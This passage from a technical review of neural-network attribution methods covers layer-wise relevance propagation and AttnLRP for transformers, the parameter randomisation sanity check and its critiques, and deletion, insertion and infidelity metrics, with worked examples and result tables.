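In a ReLU network, the basic rule adds nothing to the gradient, so LRP's reputation there depends on the other rules. Practitioners commonly combine these rules for images. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes using gamma in the layers near the input, where it makes the map smoother, and gamma or epsilon in higher layers. It identifies the need to adjust these settings for each dataset as the main drawback. Rules that keep only positive contributions can also produce maps that are nearly insensitive to the network's later layers.

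Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tested several LRP configurations on grids of four pictures, including grids where only one picture could influence the score being explained. LRP could beat every other method at keeping its attributions inside the right picture, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters, and the results were sensitive to the network's architecture. *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses an evolutionary search for this tuning. A good result after such a search is evidence for one configuration on one kind of network, and it is weaker evidence if the search optimised the same metric.

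### What it costs

LRP takes one forward pass and one backward pass, plus any extra computation its rules require. The epsilon rule requires almost none. Ancona and colleagues implemented it in TensorFlow by overriding the gradient of the nonlinearities with a function a few lines long. The gamma rule has to compute each layer's sums again with the altered weights, and the alpha-beta rule has to compute positive and negative sums separately. LRP therefore takes a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient, and unlike with removal methods, this amount doesn't grow with the number of features.

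For large models, memory can matter more than time, because the backward pass needs the stored value of every unit. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to store the values for only some layers and recompute the rest. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, and memory grows with the square root of the number of layers.

Timings don't include the work of writing and checking rules for each new architecture. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) could reuse existing LRP code for the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet18, but had to write a new implementation for the more recent NFNet. Integrated Gradients would have needed only gradients, which the software provides for any network.

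Mistakes are also easy to miss, because a wrong rule still produces a map. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the blocks in between.

### What attention and normalisation break

The rules above assume that a unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights. In the attention layers of transformers, the architecture of today's language models, the network instead computes the weights from the input. Each word receives a weighted average of vectors, called values, from the words around it. To get the weights, the network multiplies a "query" vector from one word by a "key" vector from each of the others, and a function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. Sarpong and Commey review evidence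 that quite different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction, which is a reason not to use the weights themselves as the explanation, although reading them off would be simpler than any propagation.

Three operations cause trouble:

- **Products.** An attention weight times a value is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, gradient times input gives each factor the full output of 1, so the total doubles.
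- **Softmax.** If all its inputs are zero, softmax still returns equal weights of $1/N$ for $N$ words. Part of its output therefore doesn't come from its inputs.
- **Normalisation.** These layers divide a vector by a measure of its own size or spread. Doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged, so the gradient times the input adds up to almost zero and nearly all the relevance disappears.

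*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers were unreliable. Its remedy, often called CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants. This leaves a weighted sum, to which the usual rules apply. But queries and keys then get no relevance, even though they determine which words the model attends to.

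AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, keeps the constant factor for normalisation and adds rules for the other two operations. It splits the relevance of a product equally between the factors, which for $x_1 x_2$ gives the same ½ and ½ as Integrated Gradients from a zero reference input. For softmax, the rule is

$$R_i = x_i \left( R_i' - s_i \sum_j R_j' \right),$$

where $x_i$ is an input to the softmax, $s_i$ the matching output, and $R_i'$ the relevance of that output. If all inputs are zero, they all get zero relevance, and an implicit bias keeps the rest. Achtibat and colleagues gave up strict conservation at this point on purpose, since the inputs did not cause that part of the output. In their trials, most earlier variants that forced the totals to match were numerically unstable.

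### How faithful the scores are

Achtibat and colleagues removed parts of the input in two orders, highest-scored first and lowest-scored first, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. High is good. They tested a vision transformer and LLaMA 2, a language model from 2023:

| Method | Vision transformer, photographs | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
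| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP ranks first in every column, but for different reasons on photographs and on LLaMA. On photographs, most of the gain came from the gamma rule, which is older than AttnLRP. Switching CP-LRP's ordinary layers from epsilon to gamma raised the score by 3.53, and the new attention rules added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues note that gamma's parameter still needs careful adjustment. They did not use gamma on LLaMA because its maps showed no visible noise, so the improvement over CP-LRP there comes from the new rules.

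Relevance passes through every unit between the output and the input, so AttnLRP also scores units inside the network. When a small language model completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic", one of the highest-scored units was associated with text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and strongly amplified a unit associated with sweets, and the model then placed the bears in a candy store. The amplification alone might have caused this, so it is better evidence that the sweets unit can steer the output than that the cold unit had produced "Arctic".

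*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the product rule can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. This violates implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients. For example, if the inputs to $x_1 x_2 x_3$ are 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. A network that computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ splits 24 into 12 for $x_3$ and 12 for the pair, which gives scores of 6, 6 and 12. A network that computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ gives 12, 6 and 6. Dividing the product in a single step would give 8 to each factor, so the paper suggests applying rules to larger blocks of the network.

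They also built two small digit classifiers that had the same weights and outputs but multiplied their attention matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's maps for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither network had a softmax, which in a real transformer sits between the multiplications and prevents this reordering. The experiment therefore shows that the scores can depend on implementation, but not how much this matters in practice.

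On BERT, a language model from 2018, You and colleagues compared LRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in output when one word is removed. For short film reviews, the correlation with these scores was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, which suggests that the softmax rule is a source of error. For longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When words were removed cumulatively, as Achtibat and colleagues had done, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and CP-LRP did better on the long ones.

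Leave-one-out scores can't be treated as ground truth either. They did worse than both LRP variants on the cumulative test, by a factor of about two on the long reviews. In the film review where either "superb" or "moving" is enough for a positive rating, leave-one-out gives both words a score of zero. The BERT results therefore don't overturn the LLaMA ones, but they show that the ranking of the two variants depends on the model, the texts and the test.

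### Extensions and uses since 2025

*Revisiting LRP*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, points out that earlier LRP methods assigned no relevance to the positional encoding, which gives transformers information about word order. This violates conservation, and the attribution leaves out whatever part of the output depended on position.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) saves much of the work of writing rules by attaching them to elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying arrays, instead of to whole layers. Its software, DynamicLRP, had a rule for 31,464 of the 31,465 steps in the computations of 15 models for images, text and audio. One version of Llama 3.2 needed only 24 distinct operations. Checking is still necessary, because the scores can still depend on the order of the multiplications even when every multiplication has a rule.

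Researchers have also begun to use relevance scores for purposes other than saliency maps. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version that needs one backward pass to forecasting models, and averages the size of each input's relevance over many samples to estimate how strongly the forecast depends on that input. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes AttnLRP scores while a model is running to reduce its false statements. A method that needed hundreds of passes would be hard to use this way.

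In the most recent measurements, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested LRP on three models that process the gene activity of individual cells: scGPT and two versions of C2S, built on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. The researchers ranked genes by relevance on separate sets of cells, then masked them. They specified propagation rules separately for each model, and on every architecture LRP had the highest faithfulness of the methods compared.

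## The parameter randomisation test and the failure of judging maps by eye

A trained network's weights hold everything it learned from its data. If a map shows what the network learned, replacing the weights with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this on popular attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Some methods still outlined the object in the photograph when the network could no longer recognise anything.

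### Erasing a network from the top

The main experiment used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The researchers computed maps for a photograph, replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and computed the maps again. They worked down towards the input in 17 steps until no trained weights were left. They did the same with smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Randomising one layer at a time, with the others intact, gave similar results.

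They compared each new map with the original by four measures:

- Rank correlation (Spearman's) puts the pixels in order of score and compares the two orders. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.
- Rank correlation without signs does the same after making negative scores positive, so evidence for a class and evidence against it count alike.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the averages, spread and covariance of small patches.
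- The HOG measure compares the directions of edges in each part of the two maps.

Pure noise scored close to zero against real maps on all four measures, so a high value does mean that something survived.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps did not. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided map by the Grad-CAM map, failed the test in the same way. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the guided maps identical even when the layers near the input were random. In their own runs, randomising the last layer still left the guided map unchanged.

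For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. The outline of a bird remained visible after many steps of randomisation, and three of the four measures stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A map with scrambled signs is a different explanation, because it no longer separates evidence for the class from evidence against it. A heatmap that colours pixels only by the size of their scores does not show this difference.

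Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised the wrong labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores across most of a handwritten digit. Many signs changed in the Integrated Gradients maps, but the digit was still easy to see, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. This test takes far more computation than the parameter randomisation test because it requires training another network.

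### Why an edge detector looks right

An edge detector is an image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness, using no model and no training data. Given a photograph of a bird, it outlines the bird, and a viewer who knows that the classifier answered "bird" will find the outline a convincing explanation. Adebayo and colleagues found the edge detector's output strikingly similar to the maps from guided backpropagation. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, say that researchers first judged attribution methods mostly by eye, with a good deal of confirmation bias.

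One source of these outlines is multiplication by the input. Gradient times input gives black pixels a score of 0, as does Integrated Gradients with a black reference input, so a white digit on a black background gives a digit-shaped map even for random gradients. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random vectors. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, removed the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ from Integrated Gradients, which almost halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation. They recommend looking at maps both with and without the factor.

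For text, by contrast, the maps changed with or without the factor when Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised a BERT model that rates film reviews. Each word enters the model as a long list of numbers, and positive and negative scores can cancel when they are added up over that list.

Outlines can appear without any multiplication, because a convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere in the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. Its gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

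$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. Inside a uniform area the nine ReLUs around a pixel are all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge some are on and others off, and the gradient differs. Even a random filter therefore draws edges.

### How positive-only propagation loses the class

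Sixt and colleagues found a different cause for the positive-weights rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. Passing relevance down one layer multiplies it by a matrix of shares, and under this rule no share is negative. Suppose that every layer has two units. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit sends 40% and 60%. An explanation of "cat" starts with all relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" with all of it on the second:

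| Layers passed | First unit's share for "cat" | First unit's share for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

After five layers the two explanations are nearly the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of the form $C = c\gamma^T$. For any vector $v$ of relevances arriving from the later layers,

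$$Cv = (\gamma^T v)\, c.$$

The result is always the same picture $c$ multiplied by a number. The later layers, which determine the class, affect only this number, and normalising the map for display removes it.

In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Across 200 images, maps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen class had an SSIM very close to 1 for the affected methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Comparing two classes is a useful check on its own because it takes only one extra map and leaves the network intact.

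Negative shares can prevent the collapse. Under the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a unit with one positive and one negative contribution passes on 2 and −1 times its relevance, so differences can grow. In practice, the collapse still occurred with this common setting on the networks that Sixt and colleagues tested. It did not occur with DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix, but it did when they removed the mixing. They also concede that the collapse may not matter for some uses. For example, local features may be enough to explain a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, because the disease affects the whole brain and the images contain little conflicting evidence.

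### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replaced the highest-scored patches of 1,000 images with blurred copies and measured how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which is the opposite of the ranking under randomisation.

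Part of the explanation is that noisy maps score well on the randomisation test. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, and Binder and colleagues proved that, if this covariance cannot be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Random speckle gives zero covariance even when it has no connection to the weights. Since gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, a low SSIM may show only that the maps were noisy to begin with.

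A partly randomised network also keeps much of its behaviour. If the trained lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, and a faithful map leaves the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In networks with skip connections, which carry values around a layer unchanged, randomising the layer may alter little. In ResNet-34, one such network, the logits before and after remained clearly correlated. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. If every activation in one group of units is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size, then by a theorem in the paper, the chance that the strong group contributes a positive amount and the weak group still contributes more is at most about 3%.

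A faithful map should therefore change only as much as the network does, and nobody knows how much that is. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect, but reject using it to rank the methods that pass.

The outcome also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only thing in its picture, so both a trained and a random network may produce maps that highlight it. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks had to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, the random network's maps covered both halves, while the trained network's maps covered the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the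 test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate the methods.

### Revised versions and current practice

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two fixes to the test, both of which avoid randomising from the output down. One, the smooth version, starts at the input end and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, to reduce the effect of noise. With this version, the SSIM gap between the best and worst methods on VGG-16 shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34, mostly because gradient methods did worse.

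The efficient version compares just two maps, $e$ from the trained network and $\hat e$ from a fully random one, by their entropy $\xi$, which is high when the scores spread evenly over their range:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

A positive $q$ means that the map became more disordered, as it should. With this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. But the entropy is calculated from a histogram, which records how often each score occurs but not where. If the high scores moved from the dog's head to the lawn and the mix of scores stayed the same, $q$ would be 0, the same as for an unchanged map.

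The versions differ greatly in how much computation they need. Randomising in 17 steps requires 18 maps per image, or 3,600 gradients for Integrated Gradients with 200 steps. The smooth version would raise this to 180,000, while the efficient one needs 400. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. The revised versions usually scored higher than the original, but all three scored between 0.52 and 0.74.

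Recent papers mostly report correlations. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) gives the rank correlation and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation after each step. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomises the whole network at once and uses several measures, which disagree sharply:

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
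| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Attention rollout combines attention weights across layers, and RISE averages the model's output over many random masks. RISE fails the test completely by cosine similarity, but by the other two measures its maps before and after randomisation are unrelated, since two random rankings would overlap by about 0.10. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with positive scores. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their orders are opposite. *qZACH-ViT* calls Integrated Gradients the most sensitive method on all its measures, but RISE has the lower overlap and a rank correlation slightly closer to zero.

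Rank correlation doesn't suit every model either. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which tests Integrated Gradients on a graph-based Earth-system model, avoids Spearman's rank correlation because each prediction depends on a small region. Most scores are almost zero, which would inflate the correlation.

Some methods still fail. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that, for a form of the alpha-beta rule, maps from before and after full randomisation of a vision transformer had a rank correlation of 0.45, ignoring signs. For the epsilon rule on VGG-16, the figure was 0.34. That rule is close to gradient times input on such a network, so the image itself probably accounts for some of the similarity. The paper also measures the distance between the backward calculations that produce the maps, and finds it large even where the maps look alike. The weights therefore do affect the calculation, but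 some of their effect is lost when the calculation is reduced to one score per pixel, so someone who has only the map can't see it.

### What a failure or a pass shows

If a network's use of the input changes, a faithful map has to change with it. A map that stays the same therefore counts against the method that produced it, for that network and that kind of image. This argument assumes that the network's use of the input has changed, and the objections of Binder and colleagues and of Yona and Greenfeld are about cases where it may not have.

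Passing the weight and label tests shows very little about a method. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator, then gave every pixel a random score, would pass both because its map would change completely whenever any weight changed. The map would not show which pixels mattered. Hedström and colleagues included random scores in their comparison, and in some settings these ranked above established methods, though by small margins.

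Verdicts on guided backpropagation differ widely. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still list it as their example of a method that fails such checks. But Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, rank it first for skin images on two of three networks, based on an average of six other metrics. One of the six rewards maps that change little when the image changes slightly, so a map that mostly traces edges could score well on it whatever the network computes.

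### What looking at maps is good for

Looking at maps can still be useful. Someone had to look at the horse pictures' maps to notice the source tag in the corner. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that methods of the kind that fail randomisation tests have helped to detect spurious correlations. Maps can be wrong fairly often and still be worth using to suggest hypotheses, provided that someone then tests those hypotheses on the network.

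Maps also let people who know the subject but not the network help evaluate it. A radiologist can see at once whether a highlighted patch is a bone or a label on the film, which no faithfulness score would reveal. But the radiologist can't tell from the map whether the network used that patch. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and its guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights. An expert who found the first map sensible would have thought the same of the second. Showing the two side by side would expose the problem and require only one extra map.

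## Deletion curves, insertion curves and infidelity

Unlike the randomisation test, which alters the network, deletion curves, insertion curves and infidelity alter the picture. If a map for "dog" highlights the dog's head, covering the head should lower the "dog" score more than covering an equal area of lawn. All three measures quantify this idea, and their results depend on the replacement, which is whatever the test puts where the head was. Many papers call the replacement the baseline, a word they also use for the reference input of Integrated Gradients.

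### From pixel flipping to deletion and insertion

Bach and colleagues tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on images whose pixels had only two possible values. They flipped the pixels in order of relevance and watched the output fall. A pixel in a colour photograph has no opposite value, so Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, generalised the procedure. They divided each photograph into regions of 9 by 9 pixels, filled the most relevant region with random values, ran the network, and went on to the next region. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, their measure for one image is

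$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right),$$

where $L$ is the number of steps. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and high is good because it means that the output fell early.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of each image, with random values and repeated this 10 times to average out chance effects. On 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets, LRP scored highest and an older method called deconvolution came second. On one dataset, gradient maps did worse than a control that removed regions in random order. The classifier had been trained on a different collection of photographs, and they suggest that its gradients are unreliable on images unlike its training data.

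Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the test its present form. Let $S_k$ be the set of the $k$ highest-scored features, and let $x_{\setminus S}$ be the input with the features in $S$ replaced. The deletion curve and the insertion curve are

$$D(k) = f(x_{\setminus S_k}), \qquad I(k) = f(x_{\setminus \overline{S_k}}),$$

where $\overline{S_k}$ contains all the features outside $S_k$. The deletion curve starts at the real image and removes features. The insertion curve starts at an image made entirely of replacement and restores them. The AUC is the area under either curve. With $n$ equal steps it is roughly the average height:

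$$\mathrm{AUC} \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} h_k,$$

where $h_k$ is the output after step $k$. A low AUC is good for deletion and a high one is good for insertion. AOPC is just the original output minus the average height of a deletion curve, so the two measures rank methods in the same way if everything else is equal.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacements for the two curves. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the photograph, because on a plain canvas the outline of the restored area can look like an object. An oval patch of pixels, for example, might make the network classify the image as a balloon. For deletion, they used a constant value, because networks are good at guessing what a small blurred region contained from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but they also show that neither replacement simply removes information.

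They compared four methods on ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding grey window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues developed, had the best score in every column. They say the scores are better on ResNet50 because it is the better classifier, but only the insertion scores are better there, and all four deletion scores are lower, and so better, on VGG16. A network that gives the original photograph a lower probability starts its deletion curve lower and can end up with a smaller area even if the map is no better. Scores from different networks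 are therefore hard to compare.

### What the order leaves out

Both curves use the attribution scores only to order the features. Attributions of (0.98, 0.01, 0.005) and (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) put three features in the same order, so they produce identical curves. The first assigns almost all the importance to one feature and the second divides it about equally, but deletion and insertion scores can't show which is right.

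*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposes a partial remedy. Its metrics remove or reveal the image step by step as before, but correlate the change in output at each step with the saliency score of the part that changed. A map does well if large scores go with large changes in output. The correlation still ignores the overall scale of the scores, so doubling every score would make no difference.

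Keeping the $k$ highest-scored features is the same as removing all the others, so an insertion curve passes through the same images, in reverse order, as a deletion curve that removes the lowest-scored features first. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) shows that the two scores are equal if the test handles one pixel per step and uses the same replacement for both. They are no longer equal if one curve uses constant values and the other uses blur, as in the RISE tests. Deletion that starts with the highest-scored features mostly tests whether the top of the ranking is right, while insertion also tests whether the features at the bottom are dispensable.

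The two scores can also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduces another removal method, reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, because a spread-out map restores more secondary information early. The paper attributes RISE's strong insertion scores to this. It recommends deletion as the better test because the images in the early steps of deletion are close to the real photograph, while insertion starts far from it.

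### Infidelity tests the sizes

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that does use the sizes of the scores. Suppose that the test subtracts a vector $I$ from the input $x$. To replace a single feature, $I$ contains that feature's value minus its replacement and zeros everywhere else. If the scores $\phi$ are rates of change, as gradients are, they predict that the output will drop by $I^\top \phi$. Infidelity is the expected squared gap between this prediction and the drop that actually occurs:

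$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[ \left( I^\top \phi - \left( f(x) - f(x - I) \right) \right)^2 \right].$$

Infidelity is an average over a distribution of changes that the tester chooses, and lower is better. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give amounts instead of rates, so the predicted drop is the sum of the replaced features' scores. Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing the two kinds of score.

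For example, if the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input is $(1, 1)$, replacing either feature or both with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Integrated Gradients scores (½, ½) predict a drop of ½ for a single replacement and 1 for both. If the test makes the three changes equally often, infidelity is (¼ + ¼ + 0)/3, or 1/6. The scores (⅔, ⅔) have the lowest possible infidelity, 1/9, which is above zero because a sum of two scores cannot reproduce a product. These scores add up to 4/3 instead of 1, so they violate completeness.

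Choosing the scores with the lowest infidelity is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the solution

$$\phi^* = \left( \mathbb{E}[I I^\top] \right)^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[ I \left( f(x) - f(x - I) \right) \right],$$

provided that the inverse exists. The solution depends on the changes in the test, and Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar methods are each the best possible for some choice:

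- If the test always moves the whole input to the reference input, every complete attribution gets an infidelity of 0.
- If it changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount, the gradient is best.
- If it sets one feature at a time to zero, occlusion of single features is best.
- If it sets random subsets to zero, with certain probabilities for subsets of each size, the Shapley value is best.

Infidelity therefore can't be used to choose the best method until someone decides which changes to the input matter. Yeh and colleagues argued that for photographs the test should replace whole squares, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. On ImageNet with this test, the gradient had an infidelity of 0.25, Integrated Gradients 0.24 and guided backpropagation 0.15. The scores they had fitted to minimise infidelity had the lowest, 0.04, as expected.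 Guided backpropagation beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it had failed the randomisation test. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, the gradient's infidelity was 15.99. Infidelity is in squared units of the model's output, so this doesn't mean that the gradient is 64 times worse there.

They also checked whether low infidelity helps people. They trained two networks on pictures that showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, so that one network relied only on the image and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people saw the attributions and said which half the network was using:

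| Attribution | Infidelity | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient, averaged over noisy copies | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Fitted to minimise infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The fitted scores were far more useful than the others, which left people close to guessing. But the test had replaced one half of the picture at a time, and people had to choose between the same two halves. The result shows that scores fitted to a particular question can help people answer it. It is weaker evidence that low infidelity helps when the tester doesn't know the question in advance.

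An attribution can also have perfect infidelity and still choose the wrong features. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* constructs a model with four features and an output of 20. Replacing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The paper compares three attributions by infidelity for these single replacements, and by sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the two highest-scored features:

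| Scores | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of every single-feature replacement but comes last on the other two measures. The third and fourth features are nearly interchangeable. Removing either one lowers the output only slightly because the other remains, but removing both lowers it by 19, which a test that removes only one feature at a time cannot detect.

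In all three papers that introduced these tests, the best-scoring method was one that some or all of the same researchers had helped to develop. This can happen without anyone tuning the tests, because a test and a method can share the same idea of what removing a feature means, as a model with three features shows.

### A linear model with two different best rankings

Take the linear model $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_3$ and the input $(1, 0.5, 0.2)$, for which the output is 3.3. There are no interactions and no hidden layers, and the weights are known. Replacing a feature $x_i$ by a value $r$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r)$:

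| Replacement | Drop for feature 1 | Drop for feature 2 | Drop for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.8 |

With 0 as the replacement, a deletion test should remove feature 2 first. With 0.4, it should remove feature 1 first, and replacing feature 3 makes the output rise. The deletion AUCs of three rankings, taking the average height after each step, are:

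| Order of removal | AUC, replacement 0 | AUC, replacement 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.87 | 2.87 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.03 | 2.77 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.17 | 3.70 |

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a reference input of 0 both give the first order. Integrated Gradients with a reference input of 0.4 gives the second. Each order does better than the other in the deletion test when the replacement value equals its own reference input. A deletion test that paints pixels black therefore favors Integrated Gradients measured from a black image, at least on a linear model.

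The third order comes from the plain gradient, (1, 3, 4), and has the worst AUC of the three in both columns. Yet the gradient's infidelity is 0 for every possible distribution of changes, because its scores are the weights of the linear model, which predict every change exactly. These scores are rates. When scores are amounts, even their infidelity depends on the replacement. The scores (1.0, 1.5, 0.8) predict single replacements by 0 perfectly, but their infidelity for single replacements by 0.4 is about 1.39.

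Picard and colleagues prove the general result for linear models. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th feature that the test removes and $\delta_{u_i}$ the drop it causes. The drops add up, and the first one affects all $d$ steps, the second $d - 1$ steps, and so on:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{(k)}) = d\, f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d} (d - i + 1)\, \delta_{u_i}.$$

The sum is smallest when the largest drops come first. If the replacement is 0, the drops are $w_i x_i$, so gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce the best possible ranking. This is the paper's first proposition. The same ranking is also best for insertion.

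Picard and colleagues' second proposition concerns a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of setting it to 0. The output changes by $w_i$ times the noise, whatever the feature's value was, so only the weights matter. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient is now optimal, which would be correct if the test subtracted the noise. But added noise can only raise a feature, and with positive weights it raises the output too. In the example, the order 1, 2, 3 would therefore get the lowest deletion score, and this is the reverse of the gradient's order. Whether the noise is added or subtracted, the best ranking no longer depends on the input values, so it differs from the best ranking when features are set to 0.

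### Eleven replacements on a real network

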